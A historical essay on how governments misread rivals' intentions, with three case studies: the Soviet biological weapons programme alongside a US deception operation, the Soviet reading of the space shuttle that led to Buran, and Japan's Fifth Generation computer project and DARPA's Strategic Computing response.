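The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. By the late 1960s the programme had lost favour with some of the military. In 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a secret joint decree starting a new programme, which was to use the genetic techniques then emerging in the West. In 1973 a second decree created Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and other goods. The Ministry of Defence funded it and supplied most of its staff.

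At its height the whole programme, military and civilian, had 40 to 50 facilities and employed about 65,000 people by Smithson's count. From 1975 it violated a treaty in force. It had a higher secrecy classification than the nuclear programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes this to the biological programme's illegality.

| Date | American or joint step | Soviet step |
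| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
| 1970 or early 1971 | | A leading biochemist reportedly urges the Central Committee to build new ones |
| Mid-1971 | The United States stops sending Moscow false reports of a secret programme | |
| End of 1971 | Destruction of American stocks under way | The leadership approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Both countries sign the convention | |
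| August 1972 | Soviet officials tour former American weapons buildings | |
| 1973 | | The government founds Biopreparat |
| March 1975 | The convention enters into force | |

When the Soviet leadership made its choice, the United States was still destroying its stocks and no Soviet official had toured the buildings. Proof that arrived in 1972 was too late to affect that decision, though it could still have led Moscow to reverse it.

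### What Soviet officials believed

The standard history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), draws on interviews with former Soviet weapons scientists. All the interviewees who had worked in secret laboratories had attended KGB briefings at which officers told them that the United States was still doing offensive work and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude. Others may have accepted them, because they had no independent source of information.

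The way officials told this story is evidence about its purpose. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, describes a system of clearances in which each level revealed a little more. At the second level, officials told scientists that their research would serve only to defend against an aggressive American programme. At the third, the scientists learned that their own work was offensive. Officials had therefore combined the claim about America with a claim about Soviet work that they knew to be false.

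Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States after the Soviet collapse, came to regard the American programme as a fiction that his superiors used to create urgency. In his memoir, quoted in the New York Review of Books, he wrote that the most senior officials "must have known all along" that the Americans had no serious programme after 1969. He reasoned that Soviet intelligence was among the best in the world and had found no real evidence of one. This is Alibek's inference, and he was not in the leadership when it made the decision. The Los Angeles Times (2007) examined his public claims about biological threats alongside his business interests.

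Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence, the GRU, saw the raw reports and knew that the Americans had stopped, but did not necessarily tell lower officers and civilian decision-makers. The GRU regularly gave the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures on American forces, which helped the generals win money for weapons. US Air Force estimates of Soviet missiles had served a similar purpose.

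Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never located a site in the United States where offensive work was going on between 1971 and 1992. This makes it less likely that Soviet officials sincerely believed in a secret American programme, but does not rule it out, since during the missile gap American analysts had also believed in weapons that nobody could find. Soviet officials explained the lack of evidence by claiming that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. This explanation may have seemed natural to officials who were about to hide their own programme behind a civilian organisation.

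In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four officials through former weapons buildings that the Americans were converting into cancer laboratories. He complained afterwards about the "superficiality" of the visit. Nicholas Wade, who reported on it for the journal *Science*, wrote that the conversion had hardly begun and wondered whether the visitors still suspected secret research. They could learn little about work elsewhere from a single tour of buildings that their hosts had chosen.

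### The American deception

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American research on chemical and biological weapons. Leitenberg describes how, after Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the operation used a double agent to send messages that the United States was continuing a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages ended by the middle of that year.

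Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general secretly working for the Americans, was one of the channels for the false reports.

Nixon's secret order putting the renunciation into effect, published as the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), may help to explain the lapse. Its seven addressees included the Secretary of Defense and the director of the CIA, but not the director of the FBI. While the government publicly renounced biological weapons, one part of it was secretly telling the Soviet Union that the promise was a lie. Intelligence services tend to prize information that seems to have been stolen for them, so Moscow may have given the secret message more weight than the public one.

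Historians have good evidence that the deception happened and much weaker evidence that it had any effect. Even Leitenberg and Zilinskas have described its influence in different ways:

- In their 2012 history they called it "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought that it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief.
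- In the same book they wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).
- In his 2014 testimony Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He based this on interviews with Soviet scientists, former Politburo staff and former Foreign Ministry officials.

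Leitenberg also noted that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the American reports. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence that the reports had no influence. The false reports could have had some influence, since they were arriving while advocates in Moscow were making their case. Some writers also connect the deception with an expansion in January 1973, but that came about eighteen months after the last message. At most, the deception probably strengthened an argument that powerful people were already making.

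### Who wanted the programme

The most important of those people was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with friends in the party leadership. Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, until 1964, and a generation of Soviet biologists had never properly learned the subject. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West. Former weapons scientists attributed to him the remark that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win political backing.

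In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed to use the new biology for weapons. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first defector from the programme, who never read the memorandum but heard about its contents from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Several scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and valued the programme for the influence and funds it gave him.

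He needed a military ally and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues in the Ministry of Defence thought biological weapons were useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may have strengthened these sceptics, since one reason the Americans gave for stopping was that the weapons lacked military usefulness. If so, Nixon's pledge had some of its intended effect in Moscow. Smirnov had a strong motive to argue that the pledge was false, because his programme was much easier to defend if the Americans had one too.

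In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college led with a doctor's article on "ethnic weapons", which would in theory harm some populations more than others. Soviet journals rarely printed such a piece without official approval, so Soviet officers might easily have taken one author's speculation for US policy. Zilinskas has no doubt that the article reached Smirnov, but he cites no record that it did. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals publicly accused the United States of long-standing work on genetic weapons, citing Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970. Those documents described research from before the American renunciation, so they could not show that it was false.

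The programme also had purposes that no American promise could have affected. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were meant for China. Leitenberg points out that the delivery systems the Soviets had tested could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, valued the weapons because they were cheap and would come as a surprise.

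Another possible explanation is that Soviet leaders believed the Americans had stopped and saw a chance for surprise. They could hope to be the only power with such weapons, against enemies who had no reason to prepare. The New York Review of Books interprets the decision this way, and Zilinskas lists the likelihood of keeping the programme secret among his six reasons for it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, also reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that military programmes would continue through the coming thaw with the West, so that Moscow could gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s.

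The explanations call for different remedies. Soviet leaders acting out of fear needed better proof of American restraint, but such proof would only have encouraged leaders who saw an opportunity, and the only useful safeguard against them was the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas admit that they could not settle why Moscow wanted the weapons, but the programme's long history, its sponsors' ambitions, the fear of China and the false briefings can all be explained without assuming that Soviet leaders sincerely misread the United States. Many scientists and some officers probably did believe in an American programme, which made it easier to recruit them and keep them working. Opening American laboratories might therefore have weakened the Soviet programme by changing their minds, even if its leaders already knew the truth.

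### Sverdlovsk

Western governments were too ready to believe that the Soviet Union would keep the pledge it had signed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s to be meagre and often of dubious value. Christopher Davis, a British intelligence officer who studied the Soviet programme, told PBS that people had assumed the Russians would not build weapons that the Americans had discarded as useless. He described the danger of "going to sleep after you think you've written a piece of paper".

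In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed 66 to 105 people, though some estimates are much higher. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and seized doctors' records, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. American intelligence agencies suspected that a secret weapons plant had caused the outbreak. The CIA brought in Meselson to help assess the evidence, but the convention provided no inspectors to visit the site.

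The intelligence agencies were right. The American sociologist Jeanne Guillemin later investigated in the city with a team of scientists and doctors, and they traced the outbreak to an accident at the military plant. In Alibek's account, a worker had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started up without a replacement. The first public report, in a Russian-language magazine in West Germany, gave the correct cause but put the dead at about a thousand, roughly ten times the actual number. Brezhnev responded by moving production to a remote town in Kazakhstan.

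### Admission without access

Pasechnik's defection to Britain in October 1989 gave Western governments evidence from inside the programme. Frank Malinoski, an American military doctor who joined the inspections that followed, said in PBS Frontline's *Frank Malinoski* that Pasechnik had added substance to a long-standing suspicion. The United States and Britain protested in March 1990 and raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up.

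The two sides began visiting each other's sites in 1991. A British and American team visited Soviet sites in January and found clear evidence of a weapons programme, although its hosts tried hard to mislead it. In December, Alibek joined a return visit to the United States. Kalinin had told him to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, but he found none. The visit confirmed to Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist, that the United States had kept the pledge Nixon made twenty-two years earlier. Kalinin's instruction suggests that the people running the Soviet programme had no use for evidence of American innocence.

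In early 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia, under American pressure, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. After further defections, the American and British governments concluded in September that the work was continuing. That month the three countries signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its Ministry of Defence biological sites.

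Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on access from 1993 until 1996, when they ended without agreement. Western aid programmes gained entry to the former Biopreparat and agricultural sites and helped convert them to civilian work, but the Ministry of Defence laboratories, which were most closely connected with weapons, stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and returned to the position that all Soviet work had been defensive. In 2016 Zilinskas reported that the military institutes were as secret as they had been in Soviet times.

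## The American space shuttle and the Soviet Buran, 1971 to 1988

On 17 February 1976 the Soviet leadership ordered its engineers to build a reusable spaceplane, later called Buran, largely because it saw the American space shuttle as a military threat. NASA, the civilian space agency, had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight cheap by flying about once a week. Soviet analysts checked the figures, could not find the savings, and decided that the economic case was a cover story. They were right to doubt the savings, but NASA had produced its flight projections to persuade the White House budget office, mostly for domestic reasons.

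### Why the shuttle had to fly so often

A reusable vehicle costs a lot to develop and relatively little to fly, so it saves money only if it flies often. *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the cost of developing and buying the fleet at about $8 billion. That comes to about $14 million a flight over the 581 flights NASA had planned, but more than $60 million a flight over 130 flights, not counting fuel, ground crews or the external tank that the shuttle threw away each time.

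The White House budget office made the test stricter by discounting future savings, or counting them as worth less than the same sum today. At its rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar saved ten years from now is worth 39 cents. In August 1969 its analysts compared the shuttle with the Titan III, an existing single-use rocket. At an average of 28 flights a year, the shuttle broke even only if they cut the discount rate to 1.5 percent. At 55 flights a year, it broke even at 9 percent, close to the required 10 percent. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history published by NASA, concludes that under these rules the best way to justify the shuttle was to project as many flights as possible.

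The Aerospace Corporation, a research firm with close ties to the Air Force, worked under contract to NASA. It collected lists of the satellites that agencies hoped to launch and projected 736 shuttle flights between 1978 and 1990. Even with that many flights, the shuttle would not save money if one counted only the cost of launching. By the contractor's own figures, which Heppenheimer reproduces, a fully reusable shuttle would cost $18.3 billion over the period, compared with $14.7 billion for existing rockets.

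The case for the shuttle rested on "payload effects". The shuttle had enough room for engineers to build satellites from heavy, cheap, standard parts, and it could bring satellites home for repair and reuse. These effects cut the projected cost of the satellites from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion and made the shuttle programme $14 billion cheaper overall.

Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, then discounted the shuttle's projected costs and savings to present value. Its report, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972), found that a cheaper, partly reusable design of the kind NASA went on to build would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year.

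### Sceptics in Washington

Few people at the budget office believed these numbers. William Niskanen, who ran its evaluation division, said that the flight projections "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled that satellite owners did not want an old satellite back because it was "effectively, garbage". A staff member of a White House science panel that reviewed the shuttle thought the forecasters must have been "on hemp when they were talking about sixty flights per year".

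The shuttle survived because officials argued that it would protect national confidence and jobs. In August 1971 Caspar Weinberger, the budget office's deputy director, wrote to President Nixon that further cuts to NASA would feed a belief that "our best years are behind us". He also wrote that the shuttle would employ scientists and engineers who would be hard to employ elsewhere. Nixon wrote in the margin, "I agree with Cap." Heppenheimer recounts that James Fletcher, the head of NASA, told Weinberger that a firm go-ahead would quickly create jobs. Nixon approved the programme in early 1972. The next year NASA told the congressional auditors that the shuttle's justification "in the first instance is not economics". It also raised its forecast of shuttle flights from 581 to 779.

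| Projection | Flights | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aerospace Corporation, 1971 | 736 (1978–1990) | 57 |
| Heiss and Morgenstern, January 1972 | 514 or 624 (1979–1990) | 43 or 52 |
| NASA, March 1972 | 581 (1979–1990) | 48 |
| NASA, April 1973 | 779 (to 1991) | about 60 |
| Actual flights | more than 130 (1981–2011) | between 4 and 5 |

The shuttle also cost more to fly than planned. In 1971 one contractor estimated $9.9 million a flight for a design like the one NASA chose, which would be less than $30 million in 1986 prices. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* put the cost of one additional flight at $65 million. Even before the accident, the government had been subsidizing customers' flights by an average of 50 to 75 percent, according to Resources' *Space Transportation Policy*.

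### What the Air Force asked for

NASA also needed the Air Force as a customer to reach a high flight rate. The two totals in the Mathematica study, 514 and 624 flights, differed only in whether they included certain Defense Department missions. In January 1971 NASA and the Air Force agreed on the Air Force's conditions, which were a cargo bay 15 feet wide and 60 feet long, a payload of 65,000 pounds, and delta wings. Max Faget, NASA's leading spacecraft designer, had wanted a smaller bay and straight wings.

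The Pentagon also demanded a large cross-range, the distance a returning craft can glide to either side of its path. The Earth's rotation carries the launch site well to the east during one orbit of about 90 minutes, so to land back there the shuttle had to be able to glide some 1,100 nautical miles sideways.

The Pentagon wanted to launch the shuttle from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, from which it launched reconnaissance satellites into orbits passing near the poles. *A Second Launch Site for the Shuttle?* (1978), a report by congressional auditors, estimated that the new facilities would cost the Defense Department about $1 billion and questioned the need for them.

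In 1973 NASA planners wrote two missions into the shuttle's requirements that called for these features. On mission 3A a shuttle would leave Vandenberg, release a large payload in polar orbit and land after circling the Earth once. On mission 3B it would collect such a payload and bring it back. The return load was 11,340 kilograms, and Day points out in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* that this was the mass of HEXAGON, a secret American reconnaissance satellite. The aviation press reported both missions. A Soviet reader who suspected that the Pentagon wanted short, discreet flights from California was therefore correct, although NASA later dropped the two missions.

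### The Soviet arithmetic

Several Soviet institutes began studying the shuttle soon after Nixon approved it. Yuri Mozzhorin ran the largest, the space industry's central research institute. In a 1995 interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, he recalled that his staff had been struck by how much the Americans planned to carry. They had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, and now planned 60 flights a year that would carry up 1,770 tons and bring back 820. His researchers calculated that the shuttle would save nothing, and he concluded that it "clearly had a focused military goal".

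The figure of 1,770 tons is 60 flights multiplied by the shuttle's maximum load of 29.5 tons. Mozzhorin's staff evidently assumed that every shuttle would launch full, which was more than NASA itself projected. The 820 tons coming down, which looked strange in Moscow, also had an innocent explanation. NASA's economists wanted to bring satellites back for repair, and by 1973 about a third of the planned flights were to carry experiments up and bring them straight back.

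In early 1975, Dmitry Okhotsimsky of the Institute of Applied Mathematics, which had worked out trajectories for Sputnik and the Soviet Moon probes, proposed a study of the shuttle's possible uses. His colleague Yuri Sikharulidze did most of the work. They started from an American government report that had called the Defense Department an important future user of the shuttle, but their translation called it the main user. They then asked what the shuttle did better than an ordinary rocket at each stage of a flight.

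Soviet analysts saw no military advantage in the shuttle's launch, because about two-thirds of the mass that reached orbit was the shuttle itself, and a throwaway rocket of the same size could lift about three times the payload. They saw none in orbit either, where the heavy craft could barely manoeuvre. They did see one in its return through the atmosphere, when its wings let it glide far enough sideways to land back at Vandenberg after one orbit. The Pentagon had asked for that ability, so the analysts concluded that the shuttle's real purpose was single-orbit military flights from Vandenberg. According to *Target Moscow* in The Space Review, they treated the civilian flights from Florida as "good cover", including those that would carry a laboratory European companies were already building.

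### The dive over Moscow

Okhotsimsky and Sikharulidze thought such flights would serve mainly for reconnaissance, but they also worked out how a shuttle could bomb Moscow. It would approach from the south, while most Soviet early-warning radars faced north. It would enter the atmosphere 17 minutes after firing its engines to leave orbit. Four minutes later, at a height of 67 kilometres, it would release a nuclear bomb, which would land in three to four minutes. The shuttle would meanwhile pull out of its dive, fire its engines to climb back above the atmosphere, and glide home to California. Efraim Akim, another scientist at the institute, compared the warning time of about three and a half minutes with ten minutes for a missile launched from a submarine off the coast.

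The manoeuvre was close to Sikharulidze's speciality. He had helped to design the return path of Soviet lunar craft, which dipped into the atmosphere and skipped out again before their final descent. But the shuttle's cargo bay opened at the top, and its doors could not open during re-entry, an elementary flaw in the plan that the two men did not mention. They also believed that mission 3A would pass over Moscow, although NASA had chosen its path to avoid the Soviet Union. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, who had designed a small spaceplane himself and was about to build Buran's airframe, called their study "nonsense".

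Economists in Washington and mathematicians in Moscow had much the same doubts about the shuttle's promised savings, but they explained the decision to build it differently. The Americans could see an agency fighting for its budget after the Moon landings and a president who liked astronauts. Soviet analysts assumed that a government would not spend billions without a serious purpose, which is an example of the error Jervis described, seeing a rival as more centralised and disciplined than it is. Their own country also had no civilian space agency, so they found it hard to imagine a space project without military backing.

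An implausible public reason suggests that a government has another one, but gives little help in identifying it. Mozzhorin's staff thought the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them back for adjustment. Cathleen Lewis, a curator at the Smithsonian Institution, told National Geographic that Soviet speculation centred on capturing or destroying satellites. Much of the true explanation was published in the auditors' report and the trade press, but the historian Asif Siddiqi thinks poor translation garbled what reached Moscow.

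### Who persuaded the Kremlin?

Many Soviet veterans said the bombing study led to the decision to build Buran. Boris Gubanov, for years the project's chief designer, wrote in 1998 that it had led Brezhnev to order countermeasures. Pavel Shubin, the Russian researcher who found the study and published it in 2019, also thinks it was very influential.

The dates are evidence against the claim that the study led to the decision to build Buran. The leadership issued its decree on 17 February 1976. The institute printed a first version of the study on 26 February, and its director, Mstislav Keldysh, signed it on 24 March. Bart Hendrickx, a Belgian historian of the Soviet space programme, pointed out this sequence in a 2007 book. Emil Popov, an official who took part in many of the meetings that led to the decision, had also denied in an interview with Hendrickx that the study played any role.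 Gubanov did not become chief designer until 1982, six years after the decree.

Siddiqi's explanation is that officials circulated the study to strengthen support for a decision they had already made. Even Sikharulidze wrote that after Keldysh reported to the Defence Council, the need for Buran "was confirmed". Keldysh, an influential supporter of Buran, could conceivably have passed on the idea before it was printed, but this fits less well. By Sikharulidze's own account, Keldysh doubted the project from the start and was persuaded only at a briefing in late March.

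It is less clear what did persuade the leadership. Mozzhorin's institute is a likelier source, but nobody has established when it did its work on the shuttle, and in June 1974 it had joined five other institutes in finding that a Soviet equivalent made little economic sense. The best evidence is the decree itself, which Moscow declassified almost thirty years later. Its first stated aim was to counter the "likely adversary" and its growing military use of space. The leadership had the Ministry of Defence set the specifications, and required a craft that could carry 30 tons to orbit and bring 20 tons back, close to the American capacity. Because the leaders did not know what the shuttle was for, matching its capacity was a sensible precaution.

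American officials saw some of the risk that the Soviet Union would misread shuttle flights. In February 1978 William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, objected to a proposal by congressional auditors to launch all shuttles from Florida. He warned that flights heading north over the Soviet Union would look like a missile attack, and that if a shuttle broke up on the way "a severe Soviet response cannot be discounted". The Pentagon used this risk as an argument for launching from Vandenberg, even though Soviet analysts had been alarmed by the choice of that site.

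### One flight

Buran took a large share of the Soviet space budget for about a decade. The hobby site that hosts *Soviet shuttle startup* gives the total as the equivalent of $16 billion. That figure is rough at best, because the rouble had no market exchange rate. Soviet space scientists complained that the project drained their funds. In December 1984 an American satellite photographed two Soviet orbiters at an airfield, and Washington in turn had little idea why Moscow was building them, according to The Space Review. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and the project ended in 1992.

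The American shuttle carried some military satellites, but it never flew from Vandenberg. In his 2017 memoir, Sikharulidze still defended the study and seemed to accept a colleague's unsupported claim that a shuttle had once made the dive over Moscow.

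## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981 to 1992

In October 1981 a Japanese committee told an international conference in Tokyo that the computers of the 1990s should reason, translate and hold conversations. Within about three years American companies, the Pentagon, the British government and the European Community had all started computing programmes, together worth more than $3 billion, and their advocates often pointed to Japan. Foreign readers correctly expected Japan to fund a project, but they were mostly wrong about its purpose, and many mistook the planners' most distant hopes for engineering targets. Because Japan was an American ally, they mainly feared losing an industry.

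### A committee report and a funded project

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had guided Japan's post-war growth, decided in the 1970s that the country needed a new kind of computer project. Japanese manufacturers had largely caught up with foreign ones. Koichi Furukawa, a researcher on the project, recalled that officials wanted to stop trying to catch up with the latest foreign machines and make an original scientific contribution, despite the risk. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduced Furukawa's account for American readers.

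In 1979 JIPDEC, a research centre acting for MITI, set up a committee drawn from universities, government laboratories and industry. The committee met well over a hundred times and considered several candidates, including supercomputers for scientific calculation. By the end of 1980 it had settled on machines that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge. It called these the "fifth generation" because it counted four earlier ones, which ran on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale chips.

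The committee's findings appeared in JIPDEC's 89-page *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). Committee members hoped the new machines would raise productivity in small firms, support medicine and education in an ageing society, and translate between languages. The report set goals for a whole society a decade ahead, as China's 2017 AI plan later did.

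The report was a panel's advice, and the keynote speech at the Tokyo conference, reprinted in Moto-oka's proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, has "Preliminary Report" in its title. But MITI sponsored the conference to announce a national project, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, an article in a computing journal. When Warren (1982) wrote in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* that Japan had "announced a national project", he was repeating what his hosts had told him. The funding came later. In 1982 the government decided to set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) jointly with private firms, and gave it a much narrower job than the report had described.

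ICOT was to spend ten years developing the basic hardware and software and then building a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. The project took eleven years.

| Years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | about 8 |
| 1985–1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | about 22 |
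| 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | about 21 |
| 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

MITI funded the whole project but had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, officials also drew up the detailed plan for each stage only at the end of the previous one. The Japanese government had therefore not committed ten years of funding to the project in 1981.

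Historians and journalists usually give the cost in dollars, which makes the early project look bigger than it was. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the funding at $500 million over a decade. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the final total as 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. That conversion implies a rate of 130 yen to the dollar, but the rate in the early 1980s was about 240. At that rate, the first three years, when foreign alarm was greatest, cost roughly $33 million, or $11 million a year.

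Two computer scientists who evaluated the project in 1992 thought that the report had caused some of the trouble. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, called the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy". Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that for political reasons the report had included a vision of knowledge engineering that the public "misunderstood as the final targets". One likely reason was funding, because a ministry that has to win its budget every year needs a vision that non-specialists can admire. NASA's flight projections for the space shuttle had met a similar need.

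### The technical bet

An ordinary computer carries out a list of instructions one after another. ICOT's researchers bet on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine answers a question by finding a proof. They began with Prolog, an existing language of this kind. Suppose that a program contains two facts and a rule:

- Hana is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Yuki.
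- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

A user asks who Hana's grandchild is. The machine proceeds as follows:

1. It matches the question with the rule by setting X to Hana. It now needs some Y whose parent is Hana, and some Z whose parent is that Y.
2. It matches the first condition with the first fact, so Y is Ken.
3. The second condition has become "Ken is a parent of Z". It matches this with the second fact, so Z is Yuki.

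Each match counts as one logical inference, so reaching the answer takes three inferences. In 1983, existing logic machines performed about 10,000 inferences per second, according to an American plan described in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the Pentagon's response to the project. At that speed, the answer takes 0.3 milliseconds. ICOT aimed for a machine at least 10,000 times as fast.

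No single processor could do that, so the plan was to share the work among a thousand of them, each making at least 100,000 inferences per second. The gain from sharing depends on how many separate branches a problem has. It would not help much with Hana's family, because the third step cannot begin until the second has found Ken. But if Hana had fifty children, fifty processors could each look for one child's children at the same time.

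Prolog was badly suited to parallel processing, because it tries its rules in the order the programmer wrote them and goes back when one fails. Furukawa called the lack of concurrency a serious problem. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, solved it with GHC, a language in which each rule starts with a test. Once a rule passes its test, the program commits to that rule and drops the others. Processors can then work side by side without keeping track of one another's abandoned attempts, but the program no longer searches every alternative automatically as Prolog does. ICOT based both its machines and its software on KL1, a version of GHC.

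Speed was the part of the plan that engineers could measure, but a machine that makes a billion inferences per second still needs someone to write its rules. Rules that define a grandparent are much easier to write than rules for understanding a conversation. The step from fast inference to machines that talk and translate was the weakest part of the committee's vision and the part that foreign readers found most alarming.

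### Feigenbaum and McCorduck

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University had pioneered expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of rules. The Japanese planners had consulted him and other Western researchers, and he gave an invited lecture at the Tokyo conference. Garvey recounts that Feigenbaum praised the project there and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he visited computer science departments around the United States at his own expense to warn them about the project.

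In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to dominate the computer industry and build a knowledge industry. They thought this would make Japan "the dominant industrial power in the world", and that the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

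This argument deduces Japan's plans from its needs and relies little on the text of the Japanese report. Feigenbaum also had reasons of his own to raise the alarm. American funding for AI had collapsed in the early 1970s after researchers broke their promises, and Garvey argues that the threat of Japanese success could now win money that promises no longer could. Feigenbaum had also helped to found two expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later won contracts from the Pentagon's programme. None of this shows that he was insincere. He believed in expert systems, and the Japanese government seemed to believe in them too.

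Joseph Weizenbaum, the American computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed the book in October 1983. He agreed that the Japanese claims were ambitious, but pointed out that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made nearly the same claims in 1958. Roland and Shiman report that other computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum as "chicken little".

Politicians were easier to convince. Feigenbaum told a committee of the House of Representatives that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista said the Japanese were "invading our microelectronics industry in Silicon Valley" and reminded the director of what they had done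 to American carmakers.

### Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped to design the protocols behind the internet, thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left university researchers idle. He suggested a large new programme in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese presented theirs. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Japan mainly wanted machine translation and did not pose a major threat, but that Japan's project was "a potent political lever" for getting American computer research funded.

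In September 1982 Kahn wrote a first proposal for a six-year programme costing $648 million to $730 million, which he justified by competition with Japan. He argued that the Japanese had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". He also claimed that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. ICOT's budget was about $11 million a year, so this could have been true only of a very narrow category of American spending.

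Cooper and Kahn then went to Japan and came back sure that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path, but they did not announce this. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. He told the historians that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and he claimed to have made the trip to collect material for it.

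Cooper gave this account in the 1990s, when the Japanese project had already fallen short of expectations and having doubted it made him look perceptive. But Battista's complaint of April 1983 and the drafts both suggest that DARPA was calm at the time. In Kahn's draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the reason for the programme, but the proposed research was much the same. Kahn also set a target of 100 million inferences per second for American logic machines by 1990, the lower end of ICOT's range.

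DARPA's public plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical problems in defence. Cooper insisted on military products that Congress and the generals could picture, so the plan included a robot reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the law on 8 December 1983.

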